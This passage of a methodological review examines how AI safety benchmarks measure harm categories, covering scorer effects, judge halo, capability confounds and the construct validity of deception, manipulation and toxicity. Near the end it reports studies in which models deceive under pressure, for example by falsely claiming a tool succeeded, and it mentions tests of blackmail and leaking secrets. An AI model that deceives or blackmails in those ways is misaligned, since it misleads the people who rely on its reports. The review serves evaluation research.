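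The same answers can thus be scored as nearly harmless or almost entirely unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer was also close to its maximum on the other prompt sets, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded it when comparing models but kept the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

To compare the influence of scorers and prompt sets, Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied when they changed one and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompt set changed. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models. If the two were equally important, the scorer would still have the larger effect for at least eight models 29% of the time, so the evidence that scorers matter more also depends on the size of the differences. A test that takes size into account gave a one-sided p-value of 0.05. Khan and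 Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

Changing the scorer changes the judge model, its instructions, the scale and the threshold together, so the study can't show which of them matters most. The strict JailbreakBench scorer gave the most stable results across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Among the prompt sets, HarmEval's produced the most disagreement between scorers (0.197) and StrongREJECT's the least (0.107). HarmEval's prompts were selected with a toxicity classifier, which favours offensive wording over requests with a clearly harmful answer. StrongREJECT's questions were chosen because they have specific answers that a scorer can check.

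A severe scorer can raise every model's unsafe rate without changing the models' order, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared rankings. Gemma was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. Ranks changed mostly in the middle, where one finance model's rank varied by nine places. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), which tested six models with 12 wordings of the judge's instructions, also found that the safest and least safe models kept their places and that the swaps were mainly between models in the middle.

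### Agreement by category

For the multitrait-multimethod analysis, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models separately in each of ten harm categories. For each category, they calculated the average rank correlation with the same category on other benchmarks and with the other categories on the same benchmark. The second average corresponds to Campbell and Fiske's stricter criterion.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Difference |
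|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud/deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
| Hate/harassment/violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
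| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

Four categories pass and six fail, but all four passes and three of the failures are within 0.03 of the threshold and are best regarded as ties. The other three categories, privacy, political campaigning and hate, fail by far more. A model's privacy ranking on one benchmark predicts its fraud or malware ranking on that benchmark better than it predicts its privacy ranking on another.

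Even the categories that pass are only weak evidence that categories are separable in scores. Fraud rankings from different benchmarks correlate at 0.84, but fraud also correlates at 0.81 with other categories on the same benchmark. Calculating the HTMT ratio for fraud and adult content requires the correlation between fraud on one benchmark and adult content on another, which the study doesn't report. With same-category correlations of 0.842 and 0.849, that correlation would have to be below 0.72 for the ratio to be below 0.85.

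Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that benchmarks agree better on concrete categories because it is easier to specify what counts as unsafe for them. They read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many where the line between discussing a harm and assisting with it is unclear.

Some of these prompts ask how a harmful thing works, such as how surveillance cameras or data breaches can reveal private information. A model might explain the general mechanism without giving instructions. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only details that someone could act on. Other prompts pose a hypothetical, such as how a person might react to having their travel history secretly collected. Scorers differ on whether discussing the ethics of the situation is unsafe.

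In another group, a user asks in the first person how to get someone's personal details by phone. Scorers can give more weight to the user's stated purpose or to how specific the answer is. On sensitive topics such as race and politics, models often refuse but add an explanation, and a scorer looking for any ethical concern may mark that explanation as unsafe.

These cases can change models' rankings as well as their scores. Suppose one model declines privacy questions in a single sentence and another declines but explains the issue at length. A broad rubric will rate the second model as less safe, whereas a strict one may rate them equally. This is less likely with a request to write a phishing email, because the model usually either writes it or doesn't.

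*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much ambiguous answers can affect models' ranks. On HarmBench, judges based on GPT and Llama gave the same label to about 75% of the answers from 16 small models. Yet the models' ranks varied by an average of 7.4 places under the GPT judge and 4.5 under the Llama judge, depending on how the researchers counted ambiguous answers.

Grey-zone prompts explain why scorers disagree, but the benchmarks also use different privacy prompts. The crossed design could separate the effects of scorers and prompts. If the five privacy prompt sets ranked models alike under a single scorer, the scorers would be the main source of disagreement. If the rankings still differed, the prompts would probably be testing different behaviours.

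### How secure are the passes and failures?

A category can miss the stricter criterion because its scores agree poorly across benchmarks or because all the scores on one benchmark agree very well. Malware rankings correlate at 0.78 across benchmarks, which is high, and the category misses the criterion only because the same-benchmark figure is 0.81. The looser criterion would be more informative here, but it requires the correlations between different categories on different benchmarks, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell don't report.

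The same data can satisfy one of the two criteria by a much larger margin than the other. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 18,047 school students, covering five traits, such as self-concept and achievement, in mathematics and four sciences. The school subjects take the place of methods in its matrix. The same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average. This was 0.28 higher than the correlation between different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the correlation between different traits in the same subject.

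A harm category with a margin near zero on the stricter criterion could therefore still clearly pass the looser one. Malware would pass the looser criterion if malware scores on one benchmark correlated at 0.50 with scores for other categories on another. If that correlation were 0.78, the malware label would add no information about a model beyond what any other category provides. A strong general factor makes a correlation that high realistic.

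Noise alone probably doesn't explain the large failures. If errors are unrelated, a score can't correlate with anything at more than the square root of its reliability. Privacy correlates at 0.685 with other categories on the same benchmark, so its scores must have a reliability of at least roughly 0.47 (0.685²). Two privacy scores that reliable would correlate at about 0.47 or more if they measured the same thing. The observed correlation is 0.29, although with 13 models the gap could be due to chance.

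Differences in how strictly benchmarks score could also lower their agreement. Rönkkö and Cho describe two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. Each shows zero outside its range. Both measure temperature, yet their readings correlate at only about 0.45. Similarly, a lenient scorer may separate only the least safe models from the rest, while a severe one separates only the most cautious. Their privacy rankings could then disagree even if both measured the same privacy construct. Plotting the privacy scores from each benchmark would show whether many models are bunched at one end.

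Another weak point is that Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by label. They acknowledge that prompts under the same label may not measure the same construct. One benchmark's privacy prompts might be requests for a person's address, while another's might be questions about how surveillance works. Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons for failed convergence: neither method measures the trait, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing. To find out which applies to privacy, researchers could sort the prompts from all five benchmarks under shared, narrower definitions and repeat the analysis. If requests for personal details converged across benchmarks and questions about surveillance did too, the broad category would be the problem.

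Sampling error affects every figure in the table. For a single correlation of 0.84 on 13 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. For 0.29, it runs from about −0.31 to 0.73, which includes the 0.685 that the privacy correlation would have to exceed. The published figures are more precise because they average several correlations, but those correlations all use the same 13 models.

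A few extreme models may also account for much of the agreement. Suppose two models always came last and one always came first, while the other ten were in random order. Two such rankings would still correlate at 0.54 on average. The abliterated models and Gemma come close to this pattern in the overall rankings, so correlations of 0.8 are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. The correlation for privacy is only 0.29, below even the 0.54 in this example, which suggests that the extreme models don't keep their places on every set of privacy prompts.

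Repeating the analysis without the abliterated models would show how much the other ten agree. The difference between each category's two averages also needs an interval, which researchers could get by resampling whole model families. Such intervals can be very wide. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between resistance to jailbreaks and scores on AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests to AI agents, after adjusting for general knowledge. The interval that accounts for which organisation built each model runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

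## Ruling out the format, the judge and general capability

Scores on two harm categories can correlate across models even if the categories measure different constructs. The prompts may share a format, one judge may score both categories, or both scores may depend on the model's general capability. If a shared influence accounts for 30% of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, they will correlate at 0.30.

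The influence has to affect some models more than others, as when a judge marks down long answers and only some models write them.

The scorer swaps in the crossed study and the factors that corresponded to scorer type both suggested such effects. Desai and colleagues looked for them in a much larger set of benchmarks.

### Fifty-six benchmarks under eleven labels

The researchers decided which benchmarks should agree by taking the description of what each one measures from its own paper and grouping similar descriptions under one label. Seventeen benchmarks fell under four capability labels, including reasoning and knowledge, and 39 fell under seven safety labels, including refusal, over-refusal, bias and privacy. The researchers kept 48 benchmarks after the exclusions for saturation and formatting. The labels are broader than most harm categories because one refusal benchmark may cover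 fraud, hate and weapons.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. For refusal, bias and safety detection (judging whether a text is safe), many correlations were near or below zero. When two bias benchmarks correlate negatively, models that look fairer on one tend to look less fair on the other. The gap between safety and capability was larger among models released from October 2024 onwards (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so it doesn't come from outdated models.

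A label such as bias may cover several constructs, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. The capability labels had the opposite problem. With summarisation excluded, two benchmarks with the same capability label correlated no more strongly than two with different labels, so knowing that a benchmark is labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge" is little help in predicting how models will rank on it.

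### One shared scale or two separate ones

A correlation between total scores ignores which items each model passed. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested, for each pair of benchmarks with pass-or-fail items, whether one latent scale predicts the individual results as well as two. They cut the larger benchmark to the size of the smaller, combined the two response matrices and hid a random 20% of the responses. They then fitted one-parameter IRT to the rest in two ways:

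- Shared scale: P = σ(θₘ − bᵢ) for every item.
- Separate scales: P = σ(θₘᴬ − bᵢ) for items in benchmark A, and P = σ(θₘᴮ − bᵢ) for items in benchmark B.

The first version gives each model one position and the second gives it two. If both benchmarks measure the same construct, the extra position should not help predict the hidden responses.

The researchers used AUC to measure how well each fit predicted passes and fails. AUC is the chance that a fit gives a randomly chosen pass a higher probability of passing than a randomly chosen fail. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. They averaged the AUC over both benchmarks and ten random splits, then subtracted the shared-scale average from the separate-scales average.

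| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate scales |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Ethics and any capability label | 0.012 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Using separate scales helped more for two safety benchmarks with the same label than for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. A single scale worked about as well for ethics benchmarks combined with capability benchmarks as it did for capability benchmarks combined with one another.

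All the gains look small because both versions estimate how hard each item is, and difficulty alone predicts many of the results. The published confidence intervals are narrow, at most about ±0.004, but they come from resampling items, so they don't show how much the gains would change with other models.

The shared scale's poor predictions for refusal and over-refusal could mean that the two are separate properties, or that refusal strictness alone determines both scores. Models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. The shared scale can't represent this, because it requires a model's chance of passing each item to rise with its position on the scale. It would therefore predict badly even if there were only one property.

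For this reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before pairing them with capability benchmarks. Reversing the over-refusal scores too would show how much of the 0.062 remains. Some of it would probably remain, since a correlation of −0.42 is far from −1, though noise accounts for part of the difference.

### Does format matter more than the label?

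The bias benchmarks give the clearest evidence of a method effect. BBQ and DecodingTrust both report separate scores for gender and race. If "gender bias" is a construct, gender scores on BBQ should correlate more strongly with gender scores on DecodingTrust than with race scores on BBQ. Instead, across the bias benchmarks, the correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

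Desai and colleagues then compared the influence of label and format directly, using the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. They regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the pair shared a label and whether it shared a format. Each benchmark appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The partial Mantel test allows for this by shuffling whole benchmarks to see how large the coefficients get by chance.

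When the researchers sorted benchmarks into three formats (multiple choice, free text checked by exact match, and free text scored by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When they sorted benchmarks only by whether a language model scored the answers, the coefficient was 0.526 for a shared format and −0.058 for a shared label. They conclude that having a language-model judge predicts similarity better than having the same label.

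The two-format comparison is weaker than it looks because format and label overlap almost completely. Every benchmark in the study that used a language-model judge tests safety, so among these three labels only refusal benchmarks can be scored by a judge. Most pairs with the same format but different labels therefore consist of a reasoning benchmark and a comprehension benchmark. Scores barely differ between capability labels, which by itself would push the label coefficient towards zero. A better test would include reasoning tasks scored by a judge and several multiple-choice refusal benchmarks.

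The study's one multiple-choice refusal benchmark, a version of SG-Bench, ranked models more like the other multiple-choice tests than like the free-response refusal benchmarks. This could be a method effect, but the format may also change the construct from refusal to recognition of the right answer. A model that picks the right answer from two options could still comply when a user makes the request directly.

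The choice of judge does not explain the results. Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with Llama 3.3 70B instead of Qwen3 30B, and the difference between the format and label coefficients stayed at 0.58. Several of the other benchmarks use their own specialised judges.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, had five models answer each question once as multiple choice and once in free text. Free text raised the measured safety score by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ and by 19.6 on a test of sycophancy, but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 9.2. A program that extracts the chosen letter scored the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model scored the free text, so the figures combine the effects of format and scorer.

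Average shifts like these can affect correlations only if models move by different amounts, as they did in a related experiment. Gringras ran the sycophancy questions through a program that splits a task among several copies of a model. The program left the answer options out of most copies' instructions. Compared with answering directly, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

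### BBQ accuracy and reasoning

A single benchmark can also fit another label better than its own. To test this, Desai and colleagues took the benchmark's average absolute correlation with the benchmarks under a suspected label and subtracted its average absolute correlation with those under its current label. A positive difference favours the suspected label.

For BBQ accuracy, the result was 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.23. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model may choose John because it stereotypes men or because it reasons poorly.

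The fairness part of DecodingTrust, in which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, gave a similar result. It was 0.14 closer to knowledge than to bias. A model that knows more about historical inequality may produce a larger gap between groups, which the benchmark scores as less fair. OR-Bench, the control, was at least 0.52 closer to its own label, over-refusal, than to any capability label.

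The BBQ result matters because developers often rely on this benchmark. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. BBQ also provides a separate bias score, which developers could report instead of accuracy or alongside it.

### How far a model's position carries over

If the testing method has a large effect on scores, a model's position on one set of benchmarks may be a poor predictor of its position on another. Generalisability theory, an extension of reliability analysis, estimates how well one predicts the other. It divides the variance in scores into a part due to consistent differences between models and parts that depend on the testing conditions.

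Gringras applied it to BBQ, TruthfulQA, a sycophancy test and a set of over-refusal prompts. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or divide it among copies. With four benchmarks and four ways of running the model, the generalisability coefficient is

G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₛ/4 + σ²ₘᵦ/4 + σ²ₑ/16).

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models that holds across all conditions, σ²ₘₛ is the variance from models responding differently to scaffolds, σ²ₘᵦ is the variance from models responding differently to benchmarks, and σ²ₑ is the remaining variance. A G of 1 means the models' average scores would keep their relative positions with other benchmarks and scaffolds.

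The generalizability coefficient (G) was 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variance in the models' averages reflected stable differences between models. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the random variance, far more than those differences did. Gringras estimates that tripling the number of benchmarks to 12 and doubling the number of scaffolds to eight would raise G only to 0.51.

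These figures are very uncertain because the calculation used only five models. The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. Leaving out the sycophancy test raises the estimate to 0.58, while using the data before exclusions lowers it to zero. Gringras concludes that the data can't justify using a single composite score to decide whether to release a model.

Each benchmark has its own construct, prompts and scoring rule, so the large interaction includes differences in all three. It therefore doesn't by itself show that bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal are separable in scores. To isolate the constructs, a researcher would need at least two benchmarks for each, with formats that vary independently of the topic.

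### When one verdict colours the others

Judge halo occurs when a rater's overall impression, or its verdict on one dimension, influences its other ratings. Psychologists have studied it in human raters since at least 1920, when Edward Thorndike described it. A judge model that has decided a response is a refusal might also rate it as more honest and less manipulative without considering those qualities separately. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, reports that they often mix up distinct qualities such as fluency and relevance.

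A halo effect in a judge's scores is hard to tell apart from real overlap between categories. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had one Gemini model score 8,830 responses from eight Gemini variants for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. Sycophancy correlated with untruthfulness at 0.40, and the judge's classification of responses as refusals explained 29% of the variance in its sycophancy scores.

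The first correlation could reflect a halo effect, but the rubric's sycophancy and truthfulness scales also overlap. The worst sycophancy score goes to a response that enthusiastically supports a false or harmful premise, and the worst truthfulness score goes to one that invents facts or agrees with the user's errors. A response that accepts a false premise can therefore receive both scores even if the judge is unbiased.

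In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in a pre-registered audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judge models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, three times each. A Rasch model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the competency's difficulty and the judge's severity. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores) on different competencies. Residuals correlate if, for example, a judge that rates an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to rate its argument higher than predicted.

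The average halo was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. It is still unclear whether this is worse than in people, because two comparisons had different results. In the planned comparison, trained human raters had a halo between 0 and 0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another, which suggested that the judge models had as much halo as people or more. Because the judge models had scored different essays on different criteria, Sunkavalli also had them score the English essays and analysed them together with the human raters. In that analysis, the human values were 0.36 and 0.47 on one set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other, compared with medians of 0.19 and 0.37 for the judges.

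The human ratings were the same in both analyses, so the method of estimation must have raised the values estimated from them. One likely reason is that the joint analysis had 11 judge models and only two human raters per set, so its estimates of essay quality mainly reflected the judges' scores. If a human rater disagreed with the judges about an essay as a whole, all of that rater's scores for it would differ from the prediction in the same direction, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli added the second comparison after seeing the first result and regards the question as unresolved.

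Asking for one rating at a time reduced halo. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each competency in a separate call, and median halo on the same essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. This test was also added later, but it compares each judge with itself, so it avoids the difficulties of the human comparison. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls by default to avoid halo. This requires one call per dimension instead of one per response.

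Judges do not always merge dimensions. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judge models separated four aspects of a summary's quality about as sharply as experts did and far more sharply than crowd workers did, but the judges grouped the aspects differently from the experts. A factor analysis of the judges' scores could therefore yield a plausible number of dimensions but the wrong structure.

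Halo in this sense requires a judge to rate one response on several dimensions. Most harm benchmarks give each response a single score in a single category, so the greater risk is that a judge favours a model's style in every category. Judges may also be less reliable in some categories than in others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found relatively high agreement in the violence category on whether a model had refused, and lower agreement on less observable criteria. Noisier scores in a category would make it look more separable than it is.

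### A bias that judges may share with the models they rate

Using several judges averages out their individual preferences, but not a preference they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras) provides some evidence of a shared preference. The study compared 25 models' questionnaire answers about themselves with ratings of 2,500 responses they wrote to ordinary requests. Three judge models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. No judge rated models from its own developer.

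On Responsiveness, a factor that covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with the human ratings. The human ratings were noisier, but correcting for unreliability raises this second correlation only to 0.26. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after adjusting for response length, formatting and exclamation marks. One interpretation is that training gives language models a shared idea of a good assistant, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge others.

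A single underlying factor could still explain the results. If one factor drove all three measures, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations. Self-descriptions correlated with judge ratings at 0.53, and judge ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.59, so the minimum is 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the gap could be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was significant at p = 0.04, but this was not corrected for testing several factors, and the pattern appeared on only one of the five factors.

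Agreement among judge models can't rule out a bias they share. A sample of human ratings in each harm category can reveal such a bias if there are enough ratings to score each model reliably.

### General capability

Capability can affect a safety score directly. A model may give an unsafe answer because it misunderstands a request, or a safe one because it lacks the knowledge to help. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of capability and safety scores. They ran principal component analysis on 12 capability benchmarks, used the first component as a capability score, and correlated it with safety benchmarks across up to 26 chat models. They oriented every safety score so that higher meant safer.

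| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Using facts that settle the answer | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes without such facts | −0.37 |
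| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability component explained 70.8% of the variance in the capability benchmarks, so a typical benchmark correlates with the component at about √0.708, or 0.84. By this measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were almost indistinguishable from capability tests. Ren and colleagues call this the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking two measures differ because they have different names. They warn that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

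In 2024, scores rose with capability only on the disambiguated half of BBQ, so that half may account for much of the link between BBQ accuracy and reasoning that Desai and colleagues found in newer models.

More recent studies find different relationships between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models choose harmful tools in simulated tasks. Its safety scores correlated at about 0.10 with LMArena ratings, which come from users' votes between pairs of models. The general factor in the 37-behaviour study correlated at 0.72 with a capability index.

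*Safety, or Just Capability?* shows that the choice of metric and models can change how closely a safety benchmark appears to track general capability. In one of its benchmarks, R-Judge, models read records of AI agents' actions and label them safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which averages the results for safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU. The share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, although both figures came from the same answers. Among the first nine models tested, this second correlation was 0.85.

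The researchers also compared a combined score on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to do worse in the original pool of 21, with a correlation of −0.44. In an enlarged pool of 40, the correlation was −0.16, and the interval for the change included zero. A capability correction estimated on one pool of models could therefore be wrong in size or even direction when applied to another.

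### Partial correlation

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two categories are related among models with the same general score. The researcher regresses each category on the general score, keeps the residuals and correlates them. For categories *x* and *y* and general score *g*, the result is

r(*xy*·*g*) = (r*xy* − r*xg* r*yg*) / √((1 − r*xg*²)(1 − r*yg*²)).

Suppose fraud and hate correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with general capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225. Dividing the remaining 0.0775 by 1 − 0.7225, or 0.2775, the share of each category's variance that capability leaves unexplained, gives a partial correlation of 0.28. Most of the original correlation could therefore come from capability, and the two categories have little else in common.

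The partial correlation of 0.28 is sensitive to small errors in the categories' correlations with capability. If each category correlated with capability at 0.80 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.44. With 30 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.28 runs from about −0.10 to 0.59.

Adjusting for a noisy general score removes only part of capability's influence. If the general score in the example has a reliability of 0.90, each category's correlation with true capability is 0.85/√0.90, or about 0.90. Correcting for this noise reduces the partial correlation to roughly zero. A general score that omits relevant abilities has a similar effect. The composite of MMLU and GPQA measures knowledge and reasoning but not tool use, so two tests of AI agents could still correlate after adjustment because both require it.

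Capability can also hide a relationship between two categories. If one improves with capability and the other gets worse, as ETHICS and sycophancy did in 2024, capability pushes their correlation down. Suppose two categories correlate at 0.10 with each other, and at 0.60 and −0.50 with capability. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.10 + 0.30)/√(0.64 × 0.75), or 0.58. A researcher who looked only at the 0.10 would wrongly conclude the categories were almost unrelated.

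### When the adjustment removes the construct

Removing a general capability score makes sense only if the construct under study is not part of general capability. The biosecurity questions in WMDP are meant to measure dangerous knowledge, which is a kind of capability. If those scores were regressed on general knowledge, the residuals would show which models know more or less about biology than their general knowledge predicts, but not which models know enough to be dangerous. Adjusting for knowledge can be reasonable for a category meant to measure willingness to help with weapons, because knowledge is not part of that construct.

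A general score calculated from the safety categories is riskier. Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from their comparisons, and they suggest that future work regress each benchmark on the first principal component of the whole set. In a set of mostly refusal tests, that component could be refusal strictness, and removing it would remove the construct the tests share.

The adjustment would also create negative correlations. Suppose *k* categories all correlate equally with one another. Their first component is then their average, so each model's residuals must add up to zero, and the residuals for any two categories correlate at −1/(*k* − 1). That is −0.33 for four categories and −0.11 for ten, even if the original correlations were 0.95. The adjustment could therefore make near-duplicate categories look like separate constructs. A capability score from unrelated tests avoids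 this artefact.

Adjusting for capability can remove real differences in safety, even when capability is scored separately. Companies with more money and staff may train models that are both more capable and more careful. Capability would then partly stand in for the amount of safety training, and adjusting for it would discard some of that training's effect. Correlations across finished models can't show whether this has happened. Reports should therefore give the raw figures beside the adjusted ones, as with an adjustment for release date, and explain what the general score contains.

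It is often better to keep capability out of the score from the start. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, adds a penalty for miscalibration to a second term that shrinks as accuracy moves away from 50%. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and each always states its accuracy as its confidence, both are perfectly calibrated. But the second term is 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) for the more accurate model and 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) for the other. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

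Harm benchmarks can similarly separate whether a model tried to help from whether it succeeded. AgentHarm's main score depends on how much of the harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Its scorer records refusals separately. Comparing refusals across categories would measure willingness more directly than adjusting the main score for capability.

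## Testing deception, manipulation and toxicity

Safety reports often list deception, manipulation and toxicity together, but they are different kinds of thing. Deception concerns what a person ends up believing, manipulation concerns how a person reaches a decision, and toxicity concerns what a text contains. A scorer can rate toxicity from the text alone. To rate deception, the scorer also needs the facts and often some evidence of what the model believed. To rate manipulation, the scorer needs a view of how the text influences its reader.

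### Where the definitions overlap

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) defines deception as producing outputs that systematically create or maintain false beliefs. The definition doesn't require intent, so it covers a model that invents a citation because its training rewarded fluent text. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) uses the narrower concept of lying, which means saying something one believes is false, with the intent that someone else accept it.

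*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence that people can examine for themselves. The study treats deception as a special case of manipulation because it counts only false beliefs caused deliberately. Under a broader definition that includes false beliefs caused unintentionally, an invented citation is deceptive without being manipulative. The overlap between the two categories therefore depends partly on which definitions a benchmark uses.

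For toxicity, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) uses a standard definition: a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably drive people out of a discussion. Such a comment can be true, and it need not influence anyone's decisions. Some examples show how the categories combine:

| Example | Deceptive | Manipulative | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller invents a deadline to rush a buyer | Yes | Yes | No |
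| An assistant invents a citation by mistake | Only if intent isn't required | No | No |
| A fundraiser uses true facts to make a widow feel guilty | Only if the facts mislead her | Yes | No |
| A reader sincerely calls a novelist a talentless bore | No | No | Yes |
| A campaigner spreads a false slur about a minority to win votes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three categories are therefore separable in content, even though one message can belong to all of them.

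### Kinds of deception

Shi and colleagues classify deception along three dimensions. The first is the extent to which the model selects the misleading output to advance a goal. The second is what the deception is about, which can be any of seven subjects, including facts about the world, the model's abilities and its objectives. The third is the mechanism, which can be fabrication, omission, or "pragmatic distortion", which misleads through true statements.

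The first dimension is the hardest to observe. A model may produce the same sentence, such as "This supplement has strong evidence behind it," because it lacks accurate information, because training rewarded agreement with users, or because the claim keeps the user engaged.

Shi and colleagues classified 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test fabrication, nine test omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion. Agreement between two deception benchmarks is therefore mostly evidence about fabrication. Shi and colleagues took their taxonomy from the existing literature, not from an analysis of scores, so it doesn't show that the kinds of deception vary separately across models.

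In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 11 models complete 14 linked consulting tasks for a simulated supervisor. An auditor model labelled deceptive responses by mechanism, as falsification, concealment or equivocation. Falsification was the most common, but GPT-4o and an early version of DeepSeek V3 used relatively more of the other two. These figures are shares of each model's deceptive responses, so a larger share of one type means a smaller share of the others. Testing whether the three types rise and fall together across models would require the rate of each type over all responses.

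### Inducements that change the order of models

In October 2026, Xu, Yu and colleagues published *DECEPEVAL*, a benchmark that tests whether a model's tendency to deceive is stable across situations. They gave nine models 1,532 tasks in two versions, an ordinary one and one that added pressure, a reward, weak checks or a conflict between goals. The model had access to the same facts in both versions, so ignorance is not a good explanation when, for example, an agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file doesn't exist.

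The inducements raised every model's deception rate in all three kinds of task: using tools and reporting the results, coding, and long assignments. They also changed the models' ranking. On long assignments, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest rate without inducements (3.1%) and the highest with them (99.6%).

If deception were a single trait, models that deceive more in one kind of task should also deceive more in the others. The published rates give these rank correlations:

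| Tasks compared | Ordinary version | With inducements |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use and coding | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Tool use and long assignments | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Coding and long assignments | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.08 |

The results on the ordinary versions are compatible with a moderately general tendency to deceive, but the results under inducements show little sign of one. DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 81% of the induced tool tasks and 22% of the coding tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 36% and 68%. Nine models from five companies are too few to estimate correlations precisely. Five models also had rates of 94% or more on the induced long assignments, so their order there depends on small differences. That ceiling can't explain the weak correlation between deception rates in tool use and coding.

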